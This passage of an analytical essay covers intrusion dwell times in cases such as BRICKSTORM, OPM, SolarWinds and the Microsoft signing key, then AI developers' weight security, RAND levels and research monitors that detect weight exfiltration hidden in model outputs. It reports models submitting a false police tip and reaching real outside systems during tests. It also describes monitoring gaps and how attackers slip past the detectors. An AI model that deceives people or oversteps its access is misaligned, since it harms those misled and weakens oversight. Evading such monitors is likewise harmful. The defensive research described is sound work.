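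Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for its 2025 investigations, so about half of the intrusions went undetected for longer. Of the victims, 52% first noticed evidence themselves, 34% heard from an outside organization, and 14% heard from the attackers.

### What the statistics measure

Fourteen days is short by historical standards; Mandiant's *M-Trends* for 2011 put the median at 416 days. The later figures in the table come from SecurityWeek; PYMNTS's *Majority Of Breaches Caught By Outside Source* (2015); Bruneau's *A Look at the Mandiant M-Trends 2016 Report* (2016); Kutscher's *M-Trends 2025* (2025); and the 2026 report.

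| Year of the investigations | Median dwell time | Victims who did not find the intrusion themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 days | 94% |
| 2012 | 243 days | 63% |
| 2013 | 229 days | 67% |
| 2014 | 205 days | 69% |
| 2015 | 146 days | – |
| 2023 | 10 days | – |
| 2024 | 11 days | 57% |
| 2025 | 14 days | 48% |

Part of this decline comes from ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The demand reveals the intrusion and so ends the dwell time, even if the victim's detection is poor. In 44% of ransomware cases in 2025, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker. Kutscher reports that the median dwell time in 2024 was 5 days when the attacker notified the victim, 10 when the victim's own staff found the intrusion and 26 when an outsider did.

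The median length of intrusions by criminals and spies combined can also change when neither group has become easier or harder to catch. In an invented example, investigators handle 60 criminal intrusions that each lasted 5 days and 40 spying intrusions that each lasted 300, so the median is 5 days. If the next year brings 45 criminal and 55 spying intrusions of the same lengths, the median rises to 300 days.

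Something similar, on a much smaller scale, probably explains the rise from 11 to 14 days. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to long-term espionage and to North Koreans who took remote IT jobs under false identities. Each had a median of 122 days. Among the groups Mandiant observed, the share engaged in espionage rose from 8% in 2024 to 16% in 2025, while the share seeking money fell from 55% to 41%.

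The biggest gap in the figures is the intrusions that nobody has found. In the invented example, another 40 spies who were never caught would not change the first year's median of 5 days. If investigators finally caught them all, the median would rise, making detection look worse even though it had improved. SecurityWeek reports that the longest intrusion Mandiant uncovered in 2013 had lasted six years and three months. It would have been missing from any such statistics for most of that time.

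Investigators can date an intrusion only from the earliest trace that survives. If the victim has deleted its older records, the intruder may have arrived well before that date.

The results also depend on who hires the investigators. Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *Detection at dusk* (2025) compares Mandiant's 11 days for 2024 with a median of 7 days from Unit 42, the investigations arm of Palo Alto Networks. Sophos, another security company, reported 2 days, but that figure includes customers whose networks it was already monitoring. Among only the cases where a victim had called Sophos in to respond, the median was 7 days.

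### BRICKSTORM

In September 2025, Google made public a spying campaign that used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor, or hidden program that lets an intruder return to a network. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) attributes the campaign to suspected Chinese groups and reports that the intruders stayed undetected for 393 days on average, much longer than the medians above. The victims included American law firms, software providers and technology companies.

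Comparing 393 days with 14 exaggerates the difference, because 393 is an average, which a few very long cases can pull up, and 14 is a median. BRICKSTORM's average is still more than three times the 122-day median for espionage, which is the fairer comparison.

Most companies monitor their office computers and servers with software that looks for suspicious behavior. The BRICKSTORM intruders stayed mainly on network appliances, specialized equipment that cannot run this software. Companies often left these appliances off their inventories, and their security teams did not monitor them. Even years without an alarm from the software would therefore be little evidence that the appliances were free of intruders.

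Many victims could not find out how the intruders had got in, because the relevant records no longer existed. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes 90 days as the standard time for keeping logs, the automatic records of network activity. A company that kept logs for 90 days and discovered an intrusion on day 393 would have lost the records of the first 303 days. In several cases the intruders had already removed the backdoor, and investigators found it only in old backups.

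Victims also could not rely on a quiet period after they began to respond. Yoder and colleagues describe one copy of the backdoor that the intruders installed after the victim had started investigating and set to stay inactive for months.

The campaign's full size is unknown. CyberScoop's *Officials warn about expansive, ongoing China espionage threat riding on Brickstorm malware* reports dozens of affected organizations and traces the attacks back at least three years. According to Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years*, Google expected companies to keep finding traces for at least two years after its September warning. The average of 393 days covers only the victims found by then, and intrusions discovered later could easily have lasted longer.

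### The Office of Personnel Management

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps the US government's personnel records, and in 2014 it also held the files from background investigations for security clearances. That March, the government's computer emergency team told OPM that a third party had noticed data leaving OPM's network. Officials reasonably decided to watch the intruder to learn what he was after, but in the meantime he copied manuals describing the systems that held the background files.

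On 7 May a second intruder logged in unnoticed with the credentials of a contractor that carried out background checks. By late May the first intruder was getting close to the background files, so on 27 May OPM expelled him in an operation it called the "Big Bang". According to Krebs on Security (2016), the agency was confident that the operation had worked. It probably did remove the first intruder, but it left the second in the network.

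Clean-ups often miss something because investigators start from the signs they already know. In 2011, Mandiant found 63 compromised computers among 30,000 at one technology company, and only 12 of the 63 contained malicious software. A search for malicious software alone would have missed the other 51.

The House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) records that in July 2014, after press reports, OPM acknowledged that intruders had taken material but said it included no personal information. The timeline also records that the second intruder copied the background investigation files during July and August, personnel records in December, and fingerprints around 26 March 2015.

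OPM discovered the second intruder on 15 April 2015. FCW's *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015) reports that a decryption tool introduced the previous December helped the agency notice unusual encrypted traffic. A contractor on its security team pointed out that the traffic involved a web address, opmsecurity.org, registered under the name Steve Rogers, the comic-book hero Captain America's real name. Within about a week, the emergency team had found signs that personnel records had been stolen.

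On 22 April, a week after this discovery, OPM's chief information officer testified to Congress about the 2014 theft and suggested that OPM's "antiquated technologies" might have helped the agency a little. OPM concluded only on 20 May that it had lost the background files. The *Cyber Aware Case Study* from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence, puts the losses at background information on 21.5 million people and the fingerprints of 5.6 million of them.

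The dwell time depends on which intrusion one counts. The second intruder had been inside for 343 days, but malware found in 2015 showed that someone had first gained access in July 2012, almost three years earlier. The House Oversight Committee's report, written by the Republican majority's staff, called the two breaches "likely connected and possibly coordinated". *The final word on the OPM breach?* (Robinson, 2016) notes that the committee's Democrats rejected at least some of the report.

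Nobody established exactly how or when the intruders first got in. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) explains that OPM began recording traffic to and from the background investigation system only in March 2014, so it could not tell what data had left before then. OPM's head of security operations, quoted by Business Insider, said his team had stopped the early-2014 intruders before they took anything, but the committee's account of the stolen manuals contradicts him. Krebs on Security also raises the possibility that the intruders had altered records to give clearances to people working for them, a concern to which it had found no good answer.

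### SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold a program called Orion that customers used to monitor their networks. In 2020, up to 18,000 customers installed official Orion updates to which intruders had added their own code. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service and said the intruders went on to explore the networks of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

The updates carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature, so the customers trusted them. The signature was good evidence that an update came from SolarWinds, but not that SolarWinds was free of intruders. The company's investigators found that the intruders had access by September 2019, and its chief executive later said there were signs of them from January 2019.

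The Justice Department noticed odd traffic from one of its Orion servers in May 2020, but neither the department nor SolarWinds found the cause. FireEye, a security company that then owned Mandiant, discovered the intrusion that winter. Its staff saw that someone had registered a second phone to confirm an employee's logins, and the employee said it was not his. FireEye traced the intruders back to the Orion update and announced its findings on 13 December 2020. It has never become publicly clear how the intruders first entered SolarWinds.

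### The Microsoft signing key

When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, Microsoft issues a token, a digital pass that the mail servers accept because it is signed with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can make their own tokens. In 2023 a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Because of a flaw in Microsoft's checks, tokens signed with that key also gave access to the mailboxes of companies and government departments.

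The group was reading mail by 15 May 2023. On 15 June, the US State Department's security staff noticed unusual access to its mail. The next day they received several alerts from a rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which looked for unusual programs opening mailboxes. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, the rule had given false alarms before, and this activity could also have been normal. The staff investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft. They could write the rule only because the department paid for a premium license that included a detailed log of mailbox access, which few if any other victims had.

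Microsoft at first assumed the intruders had used stolen passwords or compromised devices. On Microsoft's early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices, which proved a dead end. On 26 June Microsoft realized someone was signing tokens with its 2016 key. It eventually identified 22 affected organizations and 503 related personal accounts. The group had taken about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

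To explain how the group had obtained the key, Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, ranging from theft by an insider to a quantum computer that could break the encryption. On 6 September 2023 it announced that the group had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. But Microsoft had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, and it soon realized that its statement was inaccurate. It admitted this to the board in November and corrected the statement publicly in March 2024, after the board had asked repeatedly. Microsoft kept investigating, unlike the German navy with its captured keys, but for six months its customers had an explanation that the evidence did not support.

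Storm-0558 had also been inside Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021. It had compromised the computer of an engineer at a company that Microsoft bought in 2020, and Microsoft connected the engineer to its network without noticing the compromise. This danger was already known from Mandiant's report on 2011, which described a record number of intrusions discovered while one company was absorbing another.

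Microsoft believes that the 2021 intrusion is probably connected to the stolen key, because it knows of no other intrusion by the group. That is weak evidence, since another could have gone unnoticed. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the group got the key, and that other keys might also have been stolen.

The case therefore has two dwell times. The group read mailboxes for about a month before anyone noticed, and possibly somewhat longer, since Microsoft's logs went back only 30 days. If it stole the key in 2021, that theft went unnoticed for about two years. Counting only the mailbox access would make detection look fairly quick.

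Microsoft could have limited the damage without detecting the intrusion. It had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but that year it stopped replacing consumer keys because a manual replacement had contributed to a major outage. It also had no automatic warning when a key became too old. If the group stole the key in 2021, a routine replacement in 2022 would have made the stolen key useless before the group used it against the State Department.

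### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese group that broke into telephone and internet companies. Press reports made the intrusions public in the autumn of 2024, and by the end of that year the White House had counted nine American companies among the victims. The group obtained large numbers of call records, the content of some calls by people in government and politics, and information about court-ordered wiretaps.

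US and allied agencies later traced the group's activity back to at least 2021, and an FBI official dated it to 2019. In January 2025, the director of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said her staff had first found the group on federal networks, before they knew who it was. She said that discovery had helped investigators uncover the wider campaign.

Less is known about what the telephone companies believed. The board that had investigated Microsoft began an inquiry, but the government dismissed its members in January 2025 before they finished it. The public record does not show when the group entered each company, and outsiders have largely had to rely on the companies' word that they have removed the intruders.

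### Whether detection has improved

The share of victims who found the intrusion themselves rose from 6% in 2011 to 52% in 2025. Ransom notes cannot explain this rise, because Mandiant separately counts the cases in which the attacker notified the victim. But the published figures do not separate spies from criminals, so most of the improvement could have been in detecting criminals.

The evidence on whether spies are now caught sooner is mixed. In 2011, when Mandiant's cases were mainly crime and economic espionage, intruders went undetected for a median of 416 days. In 2025 the median for espionage was 122 days. The two samples differ, but this suggests that companies now catch some spies sooner. Intrusions using BRICKSTORM, however, went undetected for an average of 393 days, which shows that a careful group can still remain inside for about as long as the typical intruder did in 2011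 if it keeps to systems its victims don't monitor.

Like most wartime owners of broken ciphers, the owners of the compromised systems depended on outsiders to tell them of the intrusions. Customers alerted Microsoft and SolarWinds, and a third party told OPM about its first intruder, though OPM's own security team caught the second.

In the Microsoft case, customers with the right log could have found evidence of the intrusion. CISA reproduced most of the intruders' activity and concluded that they could not have avoided leaving entries in that log. Most victims had no access to these entries, and Microsoft could not supply them afterwards to customers who had not held the premium license at the time. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies provide such logs to every customer at no extra charge.

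## What AI developers know about the security of their weights, 2023 to December 2026

By early December 2026, no theft of model weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google was publicly known, though weights from Meta and Mistral had leaked earlier. The lack of known thefts offers limited reassurance, because Anthropic concedes that it cannot reliably stop the most capable foreign intelligence services, and outside reviewers rate OpenAI no higher. It is less clear whether either company would notice an intrusion by one of these services.

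### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 report sorts attackers by skill and resources and matches each kind with a security level (SL). A developer reaches a level when its defenses would probably stop the matching kind of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it would probably stop | RAND's rough idea of their effort |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
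| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state-level hackers in most of their standard operations | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The best of those hackers in most of their top-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

Even a developer that reached SL5 should expect some top-priority operations against it to succeed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes SL5 as a level that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" such operations.

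If an insider volunteers, a state may be able to steal the weights for far less than the budget RAND assigns its SL4 attacker. Theodore Hall sought out Soviet intelligence himself, and Aldrich Ames first asked the KGB for $50,000.

A rating is also a judgment about which attacks would fail, not a finding that none has succeeded.

### The ratings of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below it. The newspaper's information came from two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser,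 thought that the companies' spending on security did not match their warnings about AI and that they should have to do more.

Reuters could not verify the story, and accounts of it differ a little. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic below RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3). The difference is minor for state espionage, because RAND did not design SL3 to stop states.

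Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is fair, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether employees follow a rule or whether anyone reads the alerts. But an outsider could miss bad practice as easily as good. The US Navy's written rules for handling keys looked sound while John Walker was photographing the keys. The lack of access therefore makes the rating less certain, but not clearly too low.

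Anthropic agrees with the reviewers about state attackers in its own documents. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an appendix on the security of its weights. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, the company's protections cover criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that chain together several "zero-day" attacks, which exploit flaws still unknown to the software's makers. The report adds that no leading AI developer, Anthropic included, can currently defend against such attackers. Faisal writes that the company says it is investing heavily to be able to do so.

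Anthropic had drawn the same boundary in more detail in its February 2026 risk report. It excluded state programs that specifically target the company, and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. It defined a "sophisticated insider" as anyone who has continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. An ordinary engineer with the right permissions would count, regardless of skill.

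Excluding these insiders makes the outside rating more plausible. Anthropic calls its protections ASL-3, which is its own category and differs from RAND's SL3. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders as well as criminal groups. A company whose protections don't cover the insiders with the best access could easily be rated just below SL3, even if its defenses against outside criminals are strong.

Anthropic had little to gain from admitting these limits, so the admission is more credible than a claim of good security would be. Its claim that other developers are no better is weaker evidence, because it presumably cannot inspect their systems. OpenAI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment on the ratings.

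Other specialists doubt that companies can handle state attackers alone. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. Its top priority is a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems, followed by better sharing of information about threats and incidents. Several proposals would create business for Irregular, a security company that employs three of the paper's authors. The paper discloses this, and RAND asked its independent reviewers to look for bias.

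### What protects the weights

The February report lists ten controls. Some make theft harder by requiring a second employee to approve requests for access to the weights, allowing only approved software to run on employees' computers, and making privileged users log in again every hour. Others, such as a central system that collects logs and looks for unusual activity, should help the company notice a theft.

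One control limits how fast data can leave sensitive parts of the network. A two-terabyte file would leave in about half an hour at one gigabyte per second, but it would take more than two days at ten megabytes per second. The delay helps only if someone notices the transfer and stops it. An intruder who can stay for 393 days, the average for the BRICKSTORM groups, would have time to copy the file at an even lower rate.

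The rule about a second employee resembles the US Navy's two-person rule, which might have stopped Walker if crews had followed it. Anthropic enforces some of its controls with software, which employees probably find harder to ignore than a written procedure. But according to ai.rud.is, the August report redacts caveats to six of the ten controls and does not identify which six. There are good reasons not to publish weaknesses, but outsiders cannot judge how effective the controls are without knowing the caveats.

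The August report also predicts that protecting the weights will get harder. Anthropic keeps adding computing from suppliers whose security varies, and AI models are improving faster than defenses. The company is also making it harder to copy a model's abilities by distillation (training another model on its answers), and a rival who can no longer do that has more reason to steal the weights.

### Intrusions that came to light late

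In July 2024 *The New York Times* reported the best-known intrusion at a leading AI developer. A hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from an employee discussion forum. He did not get into the systems where the company built and kept its models, so he did not reach the weights. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but did not inform the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer information and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

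OpenAI knew about this intrusion within months, so it is mainly a case of late disclosure. It matters here because the public record of AI security was wrong for more than a year. Anyone who concluded in early 2024, from the lack of reports, that OpenAI had suffered no serious intrusion would have been mistaken. The company may have been right about who the hacker was, but outsiders could not check.

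Google was slower to discover what Linwei Ding, one of its software engineers, was doing. According to the US indictment of March 2024, he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described the chips, software and data centers that Google used to train AI models. During that time a Chinese company offered him a job as chief technology officer, and he later founded his own company in China.

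Google first noticed Ding's uploads in December 2023, when he uploaded more files from China. He told an investigator that he had uploaded the files as evidence of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted them. Later that month Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. Its staff checked security video, which showed another employee scanning Ding's badge to make it look as if he was at the office. They then searched his network activity records and found the earlier uploads, the first of them about 19 months old. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

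Unlike most owners of compromised wartime ciphers, Google discovered its loss itself. But its records had contained evidence of Ding's first uploads all along, and nobody looked until he gave them another reason to. The FBI's computers had similarly recorded Robert Hanssen's searches for his own name. Ding took documents; a theft of terabytes of weights might have been noticed sooner in the same records because the transfer would have been much larger.

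The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a smaller case. In April 2026, an outsider tipped off Anthropic about a few contractors at firms that label data for it. The contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets software use a model, and were using models outside their assigned work. This access had been available for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and reported that nobody took weights or entered its core networks.

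### Gaps in Anthropic's monitoring

Anthropic's fast response to the contractors depended on someone telling it where to look. Several other incidents in 2026 involved the behavior of its models rather than intruders, but they are also relevant to how quickly the company notices problems.

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident, a delay that the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's October 2026 article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. The incident involved no theft and took place on a public website, but it left a record that Anthropic still took weeks to find.

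Anthropic took even longer to notice that its models had reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, cites the company's account that the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter argues that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests it would have found the incidents by itself. The blogger thezvi makes the same criticism in *Anthropic Risk Report* and says models had unintended internet access 141,006 times.

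One reason was that Anthropic checked very little of the relevant traffic. It used AI models to review records of internal use, but it sampled some kinds of use at much lower rates than others. According to ai.rud.is, the incidents that led the company to raise its estimate of the risk from misbehaving models all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. If records were sampled at random and an incident produced ten revealing ones, there would be about a 2% chance of reviewing any of them. With 1,000 such records the chance would be about 86%, though the reviewing model would still have to detect the problem.

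Another gap had lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time, the filters that block dangerous biology did not run on work by outside contractors who rated the models' answers. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged, so they could not have alerted Anthropic to misuse. About 50,000 people took part in some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it still had and found no worrying misuse.

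These failures are weaker evidence about Anthropic's ability to detect weight theft than they may appear. The monitors were reading what models wrote and did, whereas a theft would more likely show up in network and access logs, which Anthropic watches with other tools. A company could be poor at monitoring its models and still be good at watching its logs. Anthropic has also responded to the failures by expanding its monitoring to most of the internal use of its leading models as agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the end of August. Even so, the incidents are a reason to ask how Anthropic has tested its theft alarms before treating a lack of alerts as reassuring.

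Anthropic has run one such test on its monitoring of models. A staff member of METR, an independent evaluation group, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 looking for ways around the monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. A similar test for weight theft would give outsiders a much better idea of how likely a theft is to be detected.

### Why past reviews age

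A careful review can also go out of date even if nobody changes the system. HAWK was a method for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or software update comes from its supposed sender. Its designers hoped it would resist quantum computers, and it was a candidate for a US standard. Experts had examined it for two years without finding a serious attack.

In July 2026 Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to a September 2026 article on PostQuantum.com.

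Cryptographers measure the strength of a key in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of steps an attacker needs to break it. Halving the strength therefore reduces the work by much more than half. If a new method cut an attack from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, the work would shrink by a factor of about 18 billion billion.

Nobody had put HAWK into use, so the flaw exposed no one, and the review process arguably worked because someone found the attack in time. But the flaw had been there for the whole two years. The experts' failure to find it was good evidence that attackers using similar methods would miss it too, but much weaker evidence that attackers with better tools would. In May 1943, the German army's mathematicians had attached a similar reservation to their estimate of Enigma's security.

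Tests of models' ability to attack computer networks have become outdated even faster. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks for this purpose. A model first beat its small, weakly defended network in April 2026. On 1 December the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network in every run they completed, without human help. The testers had hardened this network and had not deliberately planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

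GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, which is less than the budget RAND's 2024 report gave an amateur attacker. The comparison is not quite fair, because the test network was much smaller and less varied than a real AI developer's, and it had no staff watching for attacks or responding to alarms. A setup error also gave the models some extra access at the start, and the testers had switched off the safeguards that ordinary users face. But RAND assumed that skill is expensive because attackers have to hire skilled people. If a model can supply much of that skill for a few hundred dollars, a criminal group may be able to do things that RAND expected only from a state.

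A developer rated SL3 could keep all its controls in place from one year to the next and still drop a level because its attackers had improved. A review from the spring of 2026 would have assessed a company's defenses against attackers who did not yet have that autumn's models.

CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) describes an open letter from August in which more than 100 signatories, including AI developers, warned that many companies could soon face attacks that use AI. Defenders can use the same models, and Anthropic started a project to help secure important software before the general release of its strongest hacking model. Early access gives defenders a head start on repairing software flaws, but it helps less against a dishonest employee or an intruder who got in before the repairs.

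### Checking a model's answers

Much of this uncertainty would disappear if a developer could show that nobody was copying its weights out of its systems. Rinberg and colleagues have worked on this problem for the servers that run a model and answer customers' questions. These servers have to hold the weights and send out large amounts of data. An intruder who controlled one might try to hide the weights in ordinary-looking answers, and the developer could not block all outgoing traffic without shutting down its service.

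The method relies on being able to reproduce a model's output. A language model writes one token, usually a word or part of a word, at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible token, and the server uses a random number to choose among them. The random numbers are generated from a starting value called a seed. A second machine with the same model, question and seed should therefore choose the same tokens.

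For example, a model might give "cold" a probability of 60%, "wet" 30% and "mild" 10%. A random number below 0.60 then selects "cold", one from 0.60 to 0.90 selects "wet", and a higher one selects "mild". If the number is 0.72, both machines should choose "wet". If the customer's answer contained "mild" instead, the developer would want to investigate the mismatch.

The trusted machine would be separate from the servers that handle customer requests, so it could use simpler and more secure software. It would also have less work to do, because it would already have the finished answer and could process all the answer's tokens together, which is typically three to ten times as fast as generating them one after another.

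Even an honest server's output may not match exactly, because graphics chips do not always round numbers in the same way. If the random number in the example had been 0.6001, a rounding difference could have changed "wet" to "cold". Rinberg and colleagues therefore measured how likely each token was to come from an honest run, and calculated how much information could still leave undetected.

In the paper's tests on its largest model, which had 30 billion parameters, an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the outgoing traffic without being detected. The paper gives the example of a one-terabyte model on a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day. Without the check, an attacker could steal the weights in about one day. At 0.5%, the attacker could take only five gigabytes a day, so the theft would take at least 200 days, and by then the developer might have replaced the model or found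 the intruder.

The result depends on the amount of traffic and the size of the model. With ten times as much traffic, an attacker could steal the same model in 20 days. At any given level of traffic, a model ten times as large would take ten times as long. The experiments used open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, which are small by 2026 standards. The paper gives its false-alarm rate as 1% in the abstract but 0.01% in the list of results.

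At either figure, an alarm that checks every token would go off wrongly so often that staff would soon learn to ignore it. At 0.01%, it would wrongly flag one token in 10,000. Over 50,000 honest tokens, perhaps a hundred long answers, it would raise about five false alarms, and the chance of it raising none would be under 1%.

### Adding up weak evidence

In October 2026, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr tackled this problem in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* by judging whole answers and adding up the evidence from many of them. They could not simply count the answers that contained a difference, because 41 to 87% of honest answers, depending on the model, contained at least one. Honest differences usually occur where two tokens were almost tied, as in the rounding example, so a difference is more suspicious when the token that should have won was well ahead.

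The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by:

1 + λ × (A − q)

*A* is 1 if the answer contained a suspicious difference and 0 if it did not. *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ is a stake that the monitor sets using only earlier answers. If *q* is 0.1 and λ is 2, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 2.8 and any other answer multiplies it by 0.8.

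On an honest server, where one answer in ten looks suspicious, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the score does not tend to grow. If an intruder raised the share of suspicious answers to four in ten, the score would typically pass 200 after about 19 answers. The actual monitor keeps seven such scores, for different degrees of suspicion, and uses their average.

The alarm goes off when the score reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm risk the developer will accept. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set α at 0.005, so the alarm level was 200. A gambler who starts with $1 and can make only fair bets has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching $200, because a higher chance would leave him with more than $1 on average, which fair bets do not allow. By the same reasoning, an honest server has at most a 0.5% chance of ever setting off the alarm, however long the monitoring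 lasts. Another 0.5% covers the risk that the estimate of *q* was too low, which brings the total false-alarm risk to 1%.

They tested the monitor on four open models against two simulated attackers, one of whom knew more about the server's settings and could imitate honest errors better. The table shows how often the alarm went off within 250 answers.

| Model | Less informed attacker | Better informed, slow | Better informed, medium | Better informed, fast |
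|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The monitor typically caught the less informed attacker within 6 to 14 answers and never raised a false alarm. It did well against the better informed attacker on two models but failed almost completely on the other two, whose honest answers varied more. A developer would need to know which kind of model it has before relying on the alarm. The tests were also fairly small. Each used 1,000 streams resampled from a limited set of answers, so the absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it would be from 1,000 independent trials.

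Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the 2025 rule as an alarm that goes off at the first token it labels dangerous. It went off in 98 to 100% of the honest streams and in none of those from the less informed attacker. Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed this use, since they left open how a developer should combine the results. Their limit on how fast weights can leak may still hold, but a developer could not have used their rule as an alarm as it stood.

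The new guarantee holds only if the honest answers used to estimate *q* resemble the ones that the monitor later checks, with the same model, the same software and a similar mix of questions. Commercial services change all of these often, and after each change the developer might have to calibrate the monitor again on a server it already trusts. If an intruder had control during calibration, his interference would become part of the monitor's baseline for normal answers.

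An alarm with so few false positives might also stay silent for decades on an uncompromised server, so the staff would have to stage attacks regularly to check that it still worked.

### Routes the check does not cover

Both methods check only the answers that a model sends to users. Rinberg and colleagues mention other ways to steal the weights, including break-ins to the systems where developers build their models, theft of backups, and side channels, which are unintended signals such as a machine's power use. A check on answers would not detect an employee copying the weights from storage or an intruder on an unmonitored network appliance. It would also miss weights that the model leaked as part of its normal behavior, because the trusted machine would produce the same answer.

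Keri Warr, an Anthropic employee, worked on both papers, so at least one leading developer is taking the problem seriously, but this is not evidence that Anthropic runs such a check on its own servers. If it did, the check would make one way of stealing the weights much slower, and a thief who knew about it would probably choose another.

Slowing the traffic also does little to protect small secrets. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out that a leak too slow to carry a whole model could still carry a password or a short document. Some of the developers' secrets are that small. According to Faisal, the NSA warned on 2 December 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the ciphers that protect other people's data. A description of such a discovery might fill a few pages, and a spy could memorize the main idea.

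## How far the historical cases apply to model weights

In each of these ten cases, the owner went on trusting a secret after an opponent had reached it.

| Case | How long it lasted | Warning signs | Explanation the owner chose | What revealed the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigma | 12 years, with gaps | Decrypts in Warsaw, lost U-boats, an agent's warning | Operators' errors, radar, captured keys, treason | British disclosure in 1974 |
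| Naval Cypher No. 3 | 2 years, with gaps | U-boats moving to meet convoys | Agents, aircraft or prisoners | Decrypted German messages |
| PURPLE | 5 years | A warning from Germany | Lax handling by clerks | American disclosures after the war |
| Atomic secrets (Fuchs) | 7 years | His Communist past | The British had cleared him | Decrypted Soviet cables |
| US Navy keys (Walker) | 17 years | Almost none | None needed | His former wife |
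| CIA agents (Ames) | 7½ years | Arrests in Moscow | Howard, mistakes, embassy guards | Bank records |
| Embassy typewriters | Almost 8 years | An antenna in a chimney | None; inspectors found no bugs | A warning from an ally |
| Crypto AG | Almost 50 years | Customers' complaints, a press report | An older device was at fault | Leaked intelligence histories |
| OPM's second intruder | 343 days | An earlier intruder | The clean-up had worked | Odd traffic that its own team noticed |
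| Microsoft's signing key | Possibly 2 years | An intrusion in 2021 | Stolen passwords, later a crash dump | A customer's alert |

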